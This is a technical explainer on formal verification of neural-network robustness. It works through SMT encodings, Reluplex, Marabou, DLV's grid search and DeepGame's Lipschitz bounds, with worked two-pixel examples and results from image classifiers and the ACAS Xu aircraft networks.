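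The formula for an image network has the same kinds of lines, but many more of them. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used an MNIST classifier with only 24 neurons in each hidden layer. Each equation in its first layer sums 784 weighted pixels, so that layer alone adds 18,816 weights to the formula.

Some other operations can be written using ReLUs. The larger of two numbers a and b is ReLU(a − b) + b, so the solver can also handle max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each patch of an image. An absolute value |a| is ReLU(2a) − a. Each rewriting adds a ReLU and therefore another "or".

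### Two components taking turns

The logical component of an SMT solver picks one side of every "or" and passes the list of equations and inequalities to the arithmetic component. If the list is contradictory, the logical component picks differently. A solver usually also records which choices caused the contradiction, so that it doesn't repeat that combination elsewhere in the search.

With two ReLUs there are four lists to check. Once the phases are known, the margin becomes an ordinary linear expression in the pixels:

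| h₁ | h₂ | Margin | Condition for m ≤ 0 | Possible with changes up to 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0.3 | none | No |
| active | inactive | 0.3 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.3 | Yes, the difference can reach 0.4 |
| inactive | active | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | No, the sum is at most 1.4 |
| active | active | 1.5 − 2x₁ | x₁ ≥ 0.75 | No, x₁ is at most 0.7 |

Only the combination "h₁ active, h₂ inactive" is satisfiable. The image (0.7, 0.3) is one solution. Its pixels differ by 0.4 and add up to 1.0, so h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0 and the margin is −0.1. The solver returns SAT with this image or another from the same case. It can stop at the first satisfiable case, but it must rule out all four before it can return UNSAT.

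The arithmetic component usually uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. Simplex moves one variable at a time towards its permitted range and adjusts the others through the equations. In the last row of the table, the equation m = 1.5 − 2x₁ gives a margin of m = 0.5 at the original image, which is too high. Only x₁ can lower it, and at its upper limit of 0.7 the margin is still 0.1, so the case is contradictory.

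If each pixel may change by only 0.1, both stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is then at most 0.2 and their sum at most 1.2, which are too small to satisfy any row of the table. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, which means the classifier is locally robust at that radius.

The smallest change that flips the class therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and binary search narrows it down. A query at 0.15 returns SAT, because (0.65, 0.35) has a margin of exactly 0. Queries at 0.125, 0.1375 and so on return UNSAT, which raises the lower limit toward 0.15. After the queries at 0.1 and 0.2, seven more locate the threshold to within 0.001. Unlike the binary search over single haze levels, this one can't skip a failure, because each region contains all the smaller ones.

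### Why Z3 and similar solvers struggle

Z3, a widely used general-purpose SMT solver, should solve the eight lines above immediately, but the same translation works poorly for a network of useful size. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) reports that early work with general-purpose solvers was limited to networks with roughly tens of neurons.

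Katz and colleagues compared such solvers with Reluplex on two networks with 300 ReLUs each. They used eight queries, with a time limit of four hours per query. Each query tested only whether one output could reach a given value, and all eight were satisfiable.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for the solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
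| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi is an optimiser for linear problems with whole-number variables, not an SMT solver, and its encoding represented each ReLU with a pair of on/off variables. According to its logs, it finished quickly whenever it needed no case split and timed out whenever it needed one. The comparison is small, uses the 2017 versions of these programs, and was run by the developers of one of them, but the difference between 0 and 8 is too large for those reservations to matter much.

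The results are poor partly because the logical component can deduce almost nothing from the "or" lines. SMT solvers do well when one choice forces others by logic alone, as when "A or B" and "not A" together force B. In the network formula, no logical rule connects the phase of one ReLU to the phase of another, because the connections are in the weighted sums, which only the arithmetic component handles. The logical component therefore has to propose combinations of phases for the arithmetic component to check, and in the worst case it works through all of them.

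Exact arithmetic also slows general-purpose solvers. They calculate with fractions to avoid rounding errors, and the numerators and denominators can grow very long when a calculation combines thousands of trained weights. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than the rounded decimals that ordinary programs use, and a large network can require millions of simplex steps. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that keep the error small but don't strictly guarantee a correct answer, so part of its speed advantage over Z3 came from accepting a risk that Z3 avoids.

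A general-purpose solver also receives the network as an unordered collection of constraints. It has no built-in procedure for bounding each neuron's value layer by layer, from input to output. Such bounds often determine a neuron's phase before the search begins.

### Reluplex repairs first and splits later

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm by treating a ReLU as a basic constraint alongside the linear ones. Simplex allows variables to be temporarily out of bounds, and Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output to temporarily differ from the correct value for its input, for example h = 0.3 when z = 0. Reluplex corrects out-of-bounds variables first, then repairs a mismatched ReLU by changing either its input or its output, and repeats. It splits a ReLU into its two phases only if repeated repairs don't work.

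The two-pixel query with changes up to 0.2 shows how this can avoid case splits altogether. Reluplex normally sets all variables to zero at the beginning, but starting from the original image makes the run shorter:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | m | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | m is above 0 |
| Raise h₁ to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | h₁ doesn't match z₁ |
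| Raise z₁ to 0.3 by moving x₁ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | x₁ is above 0.7; h₂ doesn't match z₂ |
| Lower x₁ to 0.7 by moving x₂ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last row satisfies every line of the formula, so the answer is SAT with the image (0.7, 0.4). The second mismatch disappeared without a separate repair, and the solver never had to split the search into cases based on which ReLUs were active.

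Reluplex can't prove UNSAT by repairs alone, so it also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches. With changes up to 0.1, z₂ is at most 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, so h₂ must be 0. Since z₁ is at most 0.2, so is h₁, and the margin is at least 0.1. This contradicts m ≤ 0 and completes the proof without a case split.

At a radius of 0.1375, the same calculation is inconclusive. The bounds allow h₁ to reach 0.275 and h₂ to reach 0.075, which together would make the margin negative, although no single image reaches both values. Splitting on whether h₂ is active settles the query with two cases instead of four. If h₂ is inactive, the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.275 = 0.025. If h₂ is active, the pixels sum to at least 1.2. Since x₁ is at most 0.6375, x₂ is then at least 0.5625, so h₁ is at most 0.075 and the margin is at least 0.15.

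Katz and colleagues had Reluplex split a ReLU after repairing it five times, a threshold they chose by experiment. (Wu and colleagues (2020) give the original threshold as 20 and add that splitting sooner sometimes helps.) In Katz and colleagues' runs, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to fix the phases of all the others. The algorithm is complete because, in the worst case, it can split every ReLU and solve each resulting linear problem with simplex.

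*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) instead uses a solver called Planet, which searches for the phases explicitly. To rule out combinations of phases early, Planet adds a linear approximation of the whole network. For each undecided ReLU, straight lines enclose the graph of max(0, z) as closely as possible. Once Planet has chosen some phases, the approximation can imply others, which gives the logical component forced choices that the plain translation does not provide.

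*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that this enclosure is tighter than the one in Reluplex. In the two-pixel example with a radius of 0.125, bounding each neuron separately allows h₁ = 0.25 and h₂ = 0.05 together, so a margin of 0 cannot be ruled out and the query remains undecided. Planet's enclosure accounts for the fact that both neurons depend on the same two pixels. It gives a margin of at least 0.025, which proves the region safe without a split.

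### The aircraft experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, rather than for image classifiers. The developers of ACAS Xu had considered replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small neural networks that fit into less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

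They checked ten properties, most of which held on the networks they tested. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 4.6 days of computing and 1.5 million case splits in total, or about 37,000 splits per network. For comparison, 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ phase combinations, about 10⁹⁰. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network gave different advice from the lookup table, confirming a problem that had also appeared in simulations.

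The robustness queries have the same form as those for image classifiers, but with five input features instead of hundreds. Katz and colleagues chose five arbitrary inputs to one network and tested L∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1. For three, Reluplex proved that the advice stays the same at every radius up to 0.1. For the other two, it found counterexamples at 0.05 and proved there were none at 0.025.

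The proof time depended strongly on the radius. For one input point, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. A region ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long, with the same network and five input variables. A wider region leaves more ReLUs whose phase isn't settled in advance.

This also explains why a guarantee for every possible input is so much harder than one for a single image. The query for all inputs contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered one, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Because both inputs can vary over the whole input space, bounds settle the phases of fewer ReLUs. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Reluplex could check robustness around a single input for networks with several hundred neurons, but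 robustness for all inputs only for networks with a few dozen.

### The closest adversarial image

By repeating a verifier's check in a binary search over the radius, we can find the distance to the nearest adversarial image, up to a chosen precision, and prove that none is closer. Carlini and colleagues used this method to measure how close an ordinary attack comes to this minimum. The comparison in which a multi-path search beat the JSMA attack covered only one image, a handwritten 7, and nobody had proved that the better result was the best possible.

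Carlini and colleagues used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. They ran 90 searches, trying to change each of 10 test images into each of the nine other digits. Each search started from an adversarial image found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which improves the image step by step using gradients. Reluplex then looked for closer images until the uncertainty in the smallest distance was below 0.001. They repeated this for L1 distance and for a second version of the network with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer keeps attacking the network during training and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels.

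| Network | Distance | Completed searches | Average distance found by the attack | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

In the completed searches, the closest image was on average about 12% nearer in L∞ distance than the attack's image, on both networks. Carlini and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks are close to optimal. But in many cases the closest image was 30% or 40% nearer. There, the attack had started in a direction that led away from the closest image and got stuck at a worse solution. A small push towards the closest image was enough for the attack to find it, but random pushes hardly helped.

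More than half the L∞ searches on the ordinary network didn't finish, so we don't know how often an attack misses by this much. If the attack also did worse on those harder cases, the 12% is too low.

The measurements were also a test of whether adversarial training helps against all attacks or only the known ones. On the 35 L∞ searches that finished for both networks, the average smallest distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so an attacker needed changes about 4.2 times as large. No future attack can reduce that figure for these images and this network. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable than the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average. A proof on one small network also doesn't establish that the training works on large ones. Carlini and colleagues argue only that a defence which fails on large problems will probably also fail on small ones, where a solver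 can expose it.

The adversarially trained network was also much easier to verify, with 81 completed searches instead of 38. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer of its ReLUs changed phase, but when they counted the phase changes between each original image and its adversarial version, they found no significant difference between the networks. Their count doesn't rule out the explanation, because it compares only two images at a time, while the solver has to handle every ReLU that could change phase anywhere in the region.

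The L1 searches were slow partly because of the encoding. The program did not accept absolute values, so Carlini and colleagues expressed each one with a ReLU, which added 784 ReLUs to a network with fewer than 100. They could have avoided these extra ReLUs by using the two linear inequalities per pixel given earlier for an L1 region, which express the same limit.

The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls the method the "ground truth attack" and describes it as slow and unsuitable for large networks. It also names later methods that compute the same distance more efficiently.

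### Marabou

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues released in 2017, was a proof of concept. Its successor is Marabou, the verifier used for the runway and haze results. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much has changed since. New work still builds on Reluplex, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image.

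Marabou builds the formula from a trained network stored in ONNX, a standard file format, and a few lines of Python that set the bounds on the pixels and the condition on the outputs. Before searching, it simplifies the formula by calculating bounds for all variables, replacing every ReLU whose phase those bounds fix with a linear equation, and removing constants and duplicate variables.

Marabou still splits the query into cases by phase, but it no longer uses Reluplex by default to look for a solution within each case. The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. For one ReLU, the violation can be the smaller of h and h − z, provided that neither is negative. In the second row of the Reluplex run above, h₁ is 0.3 and z₁ is 0, so the violation is 0.3. In the last row, it is zero for both ReLUs. Reluplex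 repairs one ReLU at a time and may break another, whereas DeepSoI evaluates each step by its effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently performs better than Reluplex and always converges to a solution if one exists.

Marabou also uses the network's layer structure, which a general-purpose solver doesn't use, and reconstructs it from the constraints if necessary. After every case split, it recalculates the bounds layer by layer and passes them back to the search, which may fix the phases of more ReLUs. To make splits faster, Marabou defines an extra variable a = h − z for each ReLU before the search starts. The active phase then corresponds to a ≤ 0 and the inactive phase to h ≤ 0, so a split only changes a bound instead of adding an equation. This cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

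The complete search now also handles functions beyond ReLU and maximum, including absolute value, sign, rounding and clipping. Clipping can represent a saturated camera sensor. Marabou handles sigmoid and tanh with the enclosing and tightening method from the experiments with image generators. It can also enclose the product of two unknowns, such as a variable contrast and a noisy pixel. The search is not complete for sigmoid, tanh or these products, so some queries will end without an answer.

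Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, including some about haze on traffic signs and explanations of an MNIST classifier's decisions. Each run was limited to one processor core and one hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou solved 594 queries and came second to α,β-CROWN, which solved 721. α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on graphics processors, which can perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and its lead was clearest on larger networks. The Marabou developers planned to add graphics processor support, but *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes the program as running on ordinary processors. The MNIST networks in that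 paper's tests had up to six layers of 256 neurons, or 1,536 in total, compared with fewer than 100 in the experiments by Carlini and colleagues.

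## Searching a finite grid of changes, layer by layer

DLV, the tool that Huang and colleagues presented in 2017, chooses a finite grid of altered points, runs the network on them one at a time and checks whether the class changes. Reluplex and Marabou instead translate the whole network into a formula. DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 to help set up the grid and to turn altered neuron values back into images. Running a network once takes little compute even when the network is huge, so DLV could work on classifiers far larger than Reluplex could handle. But a "safe" answer is reliable only if no counterexample can lie between the grid points.

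### Building the grid

DLV can start its search in the image itself or in a hidden layer. Most of the image experiments start in the first hidden layer, where DLV changes neuron values instead of pixel values. It runs the original image through the network, computes the average value in that layer and selects the neurons whose values are furthest from it, up to a number the user sets.

Suppose a layer has five neurons with the values 0.1, 2.4, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8. If the user asks for two neurons, DLV selects the two furthest from the average, 2.4 (1.6 away) and 0.0 (0.8 away), and leaves the other three unchanged. Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values carry more explicit knowledge about the image, so changing them is more likely to change the class. Selecting neurons by derivatives worked less well in their experiments. This rule of choosing extreme values makes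 sense for finding failures, but it gives less support to a claim of safety, because changing a neuron with an average value may also change the class.

The user also sets a step size s and a number of steps m, and each selected value may move by at most s × m in either direction. The image experiments use s = 1 and m = 1. With these settings, the neuron at 2.4 can take 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4, and the neuron at 0 can take −1, 0 and 1.

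A manipulation moves every selected neuron by −1, 0 or +1 steps, and at least one neuron has to move, so two neurons allow eight manipulations. DLV applies manipulations in chains called ladders. The first manipulation starts from the original values, the next from the result, and so on until another step would leave the region. Together the ladders form a tree that reaches every grid point. DLV stops if it finds a misclassification. If the class stays the same along every ladder, DLV reports that the decision is safe for this region and these manipulations, and continues in the next layer.

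### What Z3 does and what the network does

To classify a grid point, DLV first needs an image that produces the altered neuron values. For layers made of linear sums and ReLUs, Z3 solves for that image, working backwards one layer at a time. For sigmoid layers, DLV applies the inverse function directly. DLV then runs the network on the image to get its class. Several images may produce the same neuron values, but one is enough because the later layers receive identical inputs from all of them.

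Some grid points correspond to no image. In the example above, a value of −1 is impossible if the five neurons are ReLUs. Z3 then finds no solution, and DLV discards the point. Discarding it is safe when the search starts one layer above the image. With two or more layers to cross, Z3 might pick values for the layer below that no image can produce, even though other values would lead to an image. Unless DLV goes back and tries those other values, it could discard a real counterexample.

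Z3 also fits the grid for each further layer to the grid of the layer before it.

| Task | How DLV does it |
|---|---|
| Select neurons in the starting layer | Ranks them by distance from the average |
| Set the region and step size in the next layer | Z3 |
| Find an image for altered neuron values | Z3, or the inverse function for sigmoid layers |
| Determine the class | Runs the network |

None of the formulas in the paper contains the condition that another class scores higher. UNSAT therefore means that a grid point has no image or that a proposed grid for the next layer doesn't fit, not that the network is robust. The claim of robustness rests on running the network at all the grid points. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes this division of labour well when it says that DLV propagates constraints relating "representative points" in successive layers.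 If the search starts in the image, there is nothing to map back, so DLV can find an adversarial image without solving a formula.

### Failures between the grid points

The paper defines two kinds of safety. A decision is safe for a region if every point in the region gets the same class. It is safe for a region and a set of manipulations if no ladder contains a change of class. Theorem 1 states that safety for the region implies safety for any set of manipulations, because the grid points belong to the region. Theorem 2 gives the converse, which is what a user cares about, for minimal manipulations. If the manipulations are minimal and no ladder contains a change of class, the whole region is safe.

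A manipulation is minimal if it can't be split into two finer ones that meet at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. If a manipulation is minimal, checking its two ends is enough. In the haze experiments, the step from no haze to a haze level of 0.2 on the CIFAR-10 truck isn't minimal, because the classifier is correct at both ends but wrong in between. A search that used this step would miss the failure.

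Theorem 2 also requires that the boxes spanned by the steps together cover the whole region. Each box has the start and end of its step at opposite corners.

To know that a step is minimal, you have to know that no such failure lies inside its box, which is close to the question the search was supposed to answer. Huang and colleagues write that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical". They point out that digital images have a smallest possible step of one brightness level. Ladders with that step would visit every image in the region, but the researchers call this impractical too. Their experiments use much larger steps. When they searched the pixels of an MNIST digit directly, a single manipulation could turn a pixel from black to white. Hidden layers have no natural smallest step, since neuron values are real numbers.

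### Refining the grid in the next layer

Huang and colleagues use a very small network to show why they examine more than one layer. It takes two numbers as input, has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, and decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. After training on 5,000 points, it was right more than 99% of the time. They took the point (3.59, 1.11) and let each coordinate move by 1 in either direction, which gives a grid of nine points. The network classified all nine the same way, so DLV reported the decision as safe in the input layer, although the class does change elsewhere in the region.

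In the first hidden layer, DLV selected two of the 20 neurons and let their activations change by 3.6 and 3.52. After mapping the new grid back to the plane, it found a point with a different class. The earlier finding that the input layer was safe therefore held only for the nine points, not for the whole region.

The new grid must refine the old one, meaning that a chain of steps in the next layer can reproduce every manipulation in the current layer. If this condition holds, safety for the manipulations in the deeper layer implies safety for those in the layer before it (Theorem 3). The search therefore gets stricter as it goes deeper, and ends at the output layer.

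Z3 has to find step sizes such that, for every point in the earlier region and every manipulation of it, there exists a chain of at most h steps in the next layer that ends in the right place. Combining "for every" with "there exists" generally makes a formula harder to solve than a Reluplex query, which requires only one assignment of values.

Huang and colleagues found that exact refinement led to very small steps and too much computation, so they required refinement only up to a precision ε. The chain no longer has to end exactly at the point where the earlier manipulation leads, as long as that point lies within the box spanned by one of the steps, and that step can be at most ε long. They set ε to 0.1 for the two-dimensional network and to 1 for all the image networks, where 1 is also the step size in the starting layer. The search can miss a failure inside such a box, just as the nine-point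 grid missed one.

### Treating feature groups as independent

With 150 selected neurons and one step each way, the grid has 3¹⁵⁰ points, too many to visit. DLV therefore searches one feature group of five neurons at a time. Each group has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 altered points, so 30 groups have 7,260 in total.

This shortcut assumes that the features are independent, so the order of the changes doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues justify the assumption with the theory that natural images are built from features of much lower dimension than the image, but they don't test whether groups of five neurons behave that way.

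The search can miss a failure on the grid, as the two-pixel classifier with the margin 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ shows. Suppose each pixel is its own group and the step is 0.2 from the original image (0.5, 0.5). Changing either pixel alone gives a margin of 0.3 or 0.1, so the class stays the same. The only failure on the grid is (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1. The search finds it if it carries (0.7, 0.5) forward from the first group to the second. If it carries (0.3, 0.5) forward instead, it checks (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), gets a margin of 0.3 both times and finds no failure.

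In the MNIST experiments, DLV found most of its misclassifications by changing at most 100 neurons, but only some by changing fewer than 30, so a typical misclassification combined changes to many groups of five neurons.

The order in which DLV visits the groups therefore matters, and DLV can choose it in two ways. Single-path search follows a fixed order, starting with the most prominent features. Multi-path search in principle tries every order, but in practice DLV uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to choose which orders to try. This method grows a tree of possible choices, plays out random continuations and returns more often to the branches that have produced good results.

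Multi-path search can find adversarial images closer to the original, as it did for the handwritten 7 on which it beat JSMA, but it may take longer. In theory, it will converge if it can sample forever, but a run that stops after an hour has explored only a sample of the paths.

### The 2017 experiments

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and tested four image classifiers.

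| Images | Network parameters | Neurons selected, at most | Time to find an adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,250,858 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs | – | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | – |

The MNIST network was more than 99% accurate. When Huang and colleagues allowed up to 40 neurons in the first hidden layer to change, or 0.2% of that layer, DLV could work through every layer to the output, and it reported the decision as safe at each one.

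On CIFAR-10, they first let 25 neurons change, then raised that number in steps of 20 to 145. The network misclassified only the most heavily altered image, which it labelled a truck. They note that people can see the alterations in their CIFAR-10 examples but would still recognise the objects.

DLV used multi-path search on the traffic signs. The network had classified a stop sign with full confidence. After about 20 minutes, DLV found an altered version that the network classified as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. Changing the classification of a speed limit sign from 80 to 30 took seconds, and the new confidence was 0.99. DLV also changed the classification of a "go right" sign to "go straight". The paper gives an L2 distance of 0.19 for the altered stop sign. If this is an average over all colour values, as the distances for the handwritten 7 appear to be, the plain L2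 distance is about 10.5. Turning 37 of the 1,024 pixels from black to white would give the same distance.

VGG16, a 2014 ImageNet competition entry, has 16 weight layers. DLV started its search in the second layer. The network classified one photograph of a street sign as "bird house" after DLV changed 6,346 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. For another street sign, DLV found no misclassification with 20,000 neurons and reported the decision as safe.

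### What "scales to VGG16" covers

The size of VGG16 is a poor measure of how much DLV verified. Its 138 million parameters make each run of the network slower, but Z3 doesn't have to solve a single formula containing all of them. Any method that only runs a network, including random sampling, can be applied to VGG16.

For the street sign that kept its class, DLV selected 0.6% of the neurons in one layer and let each move one step up or down. It divided them into 4,000 groups of five, treated the groups as independent and visited them in a single order. Huang and colleagues don't claim that the steps are minimal, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply, and the result doesn't cover the values between the grid points. In the caption below the photographs, they make a more modest claim than in the text, writing that they could not find an adversarial example.

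The other sign is firmer evidence, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the class "bird house". It may not count as an adversarial perturbation, though. *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* cites these street signs as a case where a person might easily see the alteration. The post also says the layer-by-layer approach makes the problem tractable for a solver. That is true of the formulas, which connect neighbouring layers instead of the whole network, but the search is reduced mainly by selecting few neurons and separating them into groups.

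Huang and colleagues contrast Reluplex's 300 ReLUs with 630,016 in their own MNIST network, but the larger figure seems to be a mistake. The layer sizes and parameter count fit a network with 21,632 and 18,432 ReLUs in two convolutional layers and 128 near the end, or 40,192 in total. Adding the 589,824 weights between the last two of these layers gives exactly 630,016. Even 40,192 is more than 130 times as large as 300, but Reluplex searched the whole continuous region, while DLV checked selected points.

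### DLV against two attacks

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and JSMA on 500 random MNIST images. DLV ran a single-path search in the first hidden layer. The distances are averages over the successful cases.

| Method | Setting | Images misclassified | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
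| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The fairest comparison is between the settings with success rates of 97% to 99%, because a method that succeeds only on easy images will have a small average distance. At those settings, JSMA needed the smallest changes, followed by DLV and then FGSM. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it worked through ten classes in that time, so Huang and colleagues consider the two about equally fast. FGSM was by far the fastest.

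As an attack, DLV was respectable but no better than JSMA. It was also supposed to provide information when a search found no misclassification. When the search could change 75 neurons, it found none for almost half the images. With 450 neurons, that share fell to 2%, so nearly all the images that had passed now failed. The results are compatible because the second search covered a larger region. In the first search, "safe" means only that no misclassification was found using those 75 neurons and the chosen steps, so it is badly misleading to read it as a claim about the image in general.

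### How later surveys judged the guarantee

Later authors disagree about whether DLV is sound and complete. In their 2018 safety survey, Huang and colleagues say that the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. Huang also led the work on DLV. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) also calls it sound and complete, but only for "the region and the manipulation set considered".

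*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes DLV as complete, but sound only when its search tree is minimal. The survey's own implementation builds the tree with a heuristic that doesn't guarantee a minimal tree. It therefore reports that a property holds only if computed bounds on the network's outputs prove it, and uses the grid search only to find counterexamples. This makes the implementation sound but not complete.

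*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) is the most sceptical. It classifies DLV as a discretisation method and warns that soundness is hard to guarantee because it depends on how fine the grid is and how the layers curve. It also concludes that the number of grid points can grow very rapidly and that the approach doesn't scale to larger networks, although DLV did run on VGG16.

Much of the disagreement is about what "safe" refers to. Any misclassified image that DLV finds is a real error, because the network has classified it. A completed search shows that the visited grid points have the right class. This extends to the whole region only if the steps are minimal and the search covers every combination of feature groups, and the experiments on image networks met neither condition. DLV was therefore not sound in those experiments by the definition used for the other verifiers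 here, which covers every image in the region.

### Search as a game

The same group soon stopped searching layer by layer. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes a search that changes pixels directly and needs only the network's outputs. It finds features with SIFT, an older image-processing method that marks spots lighter or darker than their surroundings. These features have a position, a size and a strength, so they are closer to what a person would call a feature than five neurons are.

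The search is a game in which one player picks a feature and the other picks pixels near it and makes them lighter or darker. In the experiments, the two players cooperate to reach a misclassified image with as few changes as possible, setting each changed pixel to its highest or lowest value. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for good moves and does not use an SMT solver.

With a limit of one minute per image, the game changed 14.1 values per MNIST digit on average. An optimised JSMA needed 17 to 20, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 8.5. Wicker and colleagues also tested the network that won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Each photograph has 37,632 input features, but the search changed the class by altering fewer than five of them on average, and it took 0.3 seconds. In a further test on 500 photographs that the network did not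 classify as a green light, the search made it classify every one as green. Changing a single pixel made the network classify one red light as green with 90% confidence.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) developed the game into a tool called DeepGame and compared it with DLV and other tools. The comparison used the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per image. On MNIST, DLV took 181 seconds on average and changed 13.0 pixels, while DeepGame took 4 seconds and changed 6.1. On CIFAR-10, DLV took 158 seconds and changed 3.5 pixels, while DeepGame took 5 seconds and changed 2.9.

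### Lipschitz bounds close the gaps

These successors also replaced the requirement of minimal steps with a checkable condition based on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the image changes. If the margin at a grid point is large enough and the outputs change slowly enough, the class can't change within the region that point covers.

In DeepGame, τ is the distance between neighbouring values on the grid and d(τ) is the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell. For n input features, d(τ) is √n · τ in L2 distance and simply τ in L∞ distance. Let g be the margin at a grid image, and let K₁ and K₂ be the Lipschitz constants of the predicted class and of another class. Wu and colleagues prove that the grid has no dangerous gaps if every grid image satisfies

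    d(τ) ≤ 2g / (K₁ + K₂)

for each of the other classes. The reasoning takes two steps. Every image lies within d(τ)/2 of some grid image. Over that distance, the score of the predicted class can fall by at most K₁ · d(τ)/2 and the other can rise by at most K₂ · d(τ)/2, so the margin can't drop below zero. The distance to the closest misclassified grid image then differs from the true smallest distance by at most d(τ)/2. For an MNIST digit and a spacing of one brightness level, or 1/255, this error is at most 0.055 in L2 distance.

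For the two-pixel classifier, the number of points to check depends heavily on how tight the constant is. The margin is 0.3 at the original image and can change by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance. A change of up to 0.1 therefore leaves a margin of at least 0.1, so checking the original image alone proves the region safe. Suppose you only know that the margin changes by at most 4 per unit. The original image then proves safety only for changes below 0.075, so the rest of the region needs a grid. The smallest margin on this grid is 0.1, at (0.6, 0.4), and it determines the spacing for the whole grid. With a spacing of 0.05, every image in that point's share of the region is within 0.025 of it, so the margin can fall by at most 0.1 and the condition just holds. The search then has to check 25 grid points instead of one.

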